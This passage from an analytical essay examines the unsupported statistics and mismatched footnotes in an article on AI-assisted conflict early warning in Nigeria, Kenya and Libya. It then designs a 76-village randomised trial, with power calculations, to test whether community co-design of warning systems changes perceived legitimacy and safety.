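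Osiriehegbe attributes the Kenyan figures, 90 percent accuracy in sentiment analysis and a 55 percent faster response, to "Wambua 2024". The article with that title, year, volume and page range is *New Frontiers in Conflict Prevention* by Kimaita and Irungu (2024), and it appeared in a different journal from the one Osiriehegbe names. In their abstract, Kimaita and Irungu argue that AI can identify conflict triggers and speed up the sharing of information, but they give no percentages. They used secondary data to explore how AI could help Kenya's warning system, so any percentages in the full text must come from other work, which Osiriehegbe would need to cite.

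Osiriehegbe reports that in Libya forecasting improved by 35 percent, engagement rose by 40 percent and tension fell by 25 percent, and attributes all three figures to Alavi and colleagues, who include Martin Wählisch. In a later article, Wählisch and Kufus cite the Alavi study as an example of research that "remains descriptive" and is often about single cases. They also explain that the UN held large online dialogues in Libya in 2020 and 2021, with AI support, about security, the economy and politics. A forecasting gain is an odd result for such dialogues, because asking people what they think of a ceasefire is not forecasting. Wählisch and Kufus put a 2024 article by Niyitunga in the same descriptive group, and Osiriehegbe attributes a 50 percent figure for civic engagement to that article.

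Every footnote in Osiriehegbe's main table of AI tools leads to a different work from the one named beside it, so the footnotes don't help readers check the table.

| Figure | Source named in the table | Work in the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sentiment accuracy | "Wambua", on Kenya | Ibrahim Musa, on the many actors in Nigeria's conflicts |
| 40% fewer false alarms | UN Global Pulse | Chika Ezeanya, on trust in Nigeria's conflict monitoring |
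| 35% better forecasting | Alavi and colleagues, on Libya | Emily Allman, on technology and peacebuilding |
| 80% engagement boost | Ianese | Marcus Lee, on decisions by people and machines |

Misnumbered footnotes could explain part of this. Elsewhere in the article, a footnote often fits a sentence one or two places away, as happens when someone adds a reference late and doesn't renumber the rest. But misnumbering doesn't explain the 80 percent figure, because the table names its source and that source doesn't contain the figure.

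Osiriehegbe attributes the "70% benefit-risk ratio favoring hybrid use" to the same table but gives no formula. The four benefits in the table add up to 245 and the four challenges, such as "30% dialect bias", to 115. Benefits therefore make up 245 of 360, or 68 percent, which may be where the figure comes from. If so, it adds together accuracy, false alarms, forecasting and engagement, which have no common unit. The table also lists only AI tools, with no row for hybrid use, so it cannot show that a hybrid is better than a fully automated system. Two pages later, the article puts the advantage of hybrids at 60 percent and credits Romano. It also mentions "50% legitimacy via Mercy Corps" without explaining what the percentage measures.

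Every percentage in the article is a multiple of five, whereas only about one in five whole-number percentages would be if the results were unrounded. Rounding could explain this, but it does not explain why the article reports 35 percent for at least six different things: better trend detection, better forecasting, more legitimacy, lost nuance, more accurate hotspots in Nigeria, and innovation.

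Osiriehegbe works for the Institute for Peace and Conflict Resolution in Abuja, which helps coordinate the Nigerian system, and declares no conflict of interest. The article recommends collecting data that reflect Nigeria's languages, training analysts and keeping communities involved. This advice is mostly sensible and doesn't depend on the percentages. However, another author could quote "35%" or "80%" and cite the article, which would make the figures look well sourced and add a step for anyone tracing them.

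### A trial with 76 villages

A trial could measure whether co-design changes perceived legitimacy. For example, 76 villages in a region could all get warnings from the same model, with the same responders. In 38 villages chosen by lottery, residents would share the decisions about what counts as a threat, how many false alarms to tolerate and who receives the alerts. The other 38 would have just as many meetings with the same staff, where residents could ask about the system but not decide anything. These meetings would let the trial separate the effect of shared decisions from the effect of friendly contact with staff.

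The number of villages depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose 50 percent of people trust the system in the comparison villages, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60 percent. If they accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise, each group needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4\big]}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384$$

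1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a two-sided 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Among the ten practitioners from Kenya and Sudan, one changed answer would have moved the result by the same ten percentage points.

This formula assumes that every answer is independent, but people in one village hear the same rumours and remember the same false alarm. Researchers describe how alike their answers are with the intra-village correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if neighbours are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everybody in a village answers identically. With $m$ people interviewed per village, the sample must grow by a factor of

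$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.05=1.95$$

when $m$ is 20 and $\rho$ is 0.05. That makes about 750 people per group, or 38 villages with 20 people each. Other assumptions change the answer a good deal:

| Rise to detect | People per village | Intra-village correlation | Villages per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 20 | 0.05 | 38 | 760 |
| 50% to 60% | 40 | 0.05 | 29 | 1,160 |
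| 50% to 60% | 20 | 0.10 | 56 | 1,120 |
| 50% to 55% | 20 | 0.05 | 153 | 3,060 |

Doubling the interviews in each village reduces the number of villages needed by only nine per group, so adding villages is usually a better use of money if travel is affordable. The correlation may well exceed 0.05 in a divided region, because farmers in one village and herders in another can have opposite views of the same ministry. Running separate lotteries for farmers' and herders' villages would recover some of the lost precision.

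The same 76 villages could also test human review. Half of each group would get alerts straight from the model, and the other half would get alerts that an analyst had checked, giving four sets of 19 villages. The test of review would still compare 38 villages with 38. The trial would be too small to show whether co-design matters more when a person also reviews the alerts, because detecting a ten-point difference between the effects of co-design with and without review would take four times as many villages, or 304.

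Getting honest answers would take more than random assignment. Interviewers should come from outside the project and choose households at random rather than from the attendance list, since the people who object most may have stayed away from the meetings. In a place like Karvane, they would have to visit in the dry season to find the herders. A ballot-style answer sheet that the interviewer never sees would help people who are afraid to criticise a system their chief supports.

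Asking residents "Do you trust the warnings?" mostly measures reliability. To measure legitimacy, researchers should ask "Do the people who run this system have the right to send warnings about your village?" A harder test is "Would you still want the system if its last warning had been about your own side?" Researchers should ask these questions before the system starts, again after some months, and again once people have been through a false alarm and an attack the system missed. They should also record what residents do, such as whether they report threats or act on alerts, because people may give interviewers polite answers.

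Neighbouring villages will talk to each other and forward alerts, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of the effect. Putting close neighbours in the same group reduces this but leaves fewer independent units. If residents choose a different alert threshold, trust may change because the alerts have changed. That is still an effect of co-design, but the researchers would have to track false alarms and missed attacks in every village to recognise it.

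A trial of this size would cover more than four times as many villages as Voix des Kivus. It would be expensive as a research project, but much cheaper as part of a system that is expanding anyway. No agency can start co-design in 76 villages in the same month, so it could choose by lottery which ones go first and survey the others while they wait. The waiting villages would still receive warnings, so nobody would lose protection because of the trial.

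### Trust that a system has not earned

Even a clear rise in trust could leave residents less safe. Suppose one system warns of 80 percent of attacks, and 50 percent of residents trust it. Another warns of only 40 percent of attacks but has better meetings, and 60 percent of residents trust it. Assume that people who trust a system act on its alerts and stop taking their own precautions when there is no alert.

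| | Better forecasts | Better meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the system warns of | 80% | 40% |
| Residents who trust it | 50% | 60% |
| Residents who get a warning and act on it, in an average attack | 40% | 24% |
| Residents whom an attack catches relying on the system's silence | 10% | 36% |

If a trial measured only trust, the system with the better meetings would score higher, even though it would protect fewer people and leave more than three times as many exposed.

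Human review can produce the same mistake. Participants in *Ties of Trust* raised their accuracy ratings after learning about human checkers. An alert marked "checked by an analyst" might reassure people in Karvane in the same way, but the mark would look the same whether the analyst was the careful reviewer from the earlier example or the distrustful one.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a related objection to judging oversight by how well the overseer performs. It argues that what matters most is whether the person affected by a decision can still understand, question and reshape it. In an early warning system, researchers can check part of this without asking people how they feel. They can record how many residents asked for a correction, how many got one, how long it took, and whether herders' requests succeeded as often as farmers'.

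They can also measure whether trust matches performance. An interviewer could ask, "Out of the next ten alerts, how many do you think will be followed by violence?" If violence follows 33 percent of the alerts the office forwards, a good answer is about three. Suppose the average answer is eight in the comparison villages and four in the villages with co-design. Co-design would look like a failure in a survey that measured only confidence, even though residents of the co-design villages would have a much more accurate idea of what an alert means. The Sudanese participant who lowered her score from five to three may also have been right, since the finished classifier missed six in ten hateful posts.

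Some distrust has nothing to do with accuracy. If a system passes herders' routes to a ministry that arrests their leaders, the herders are right to reject it however good its forecasts are, and persuading them to trust it would put them in danger. A trial should therefore publish, along with its trust scores, who received the data and what they did with it.
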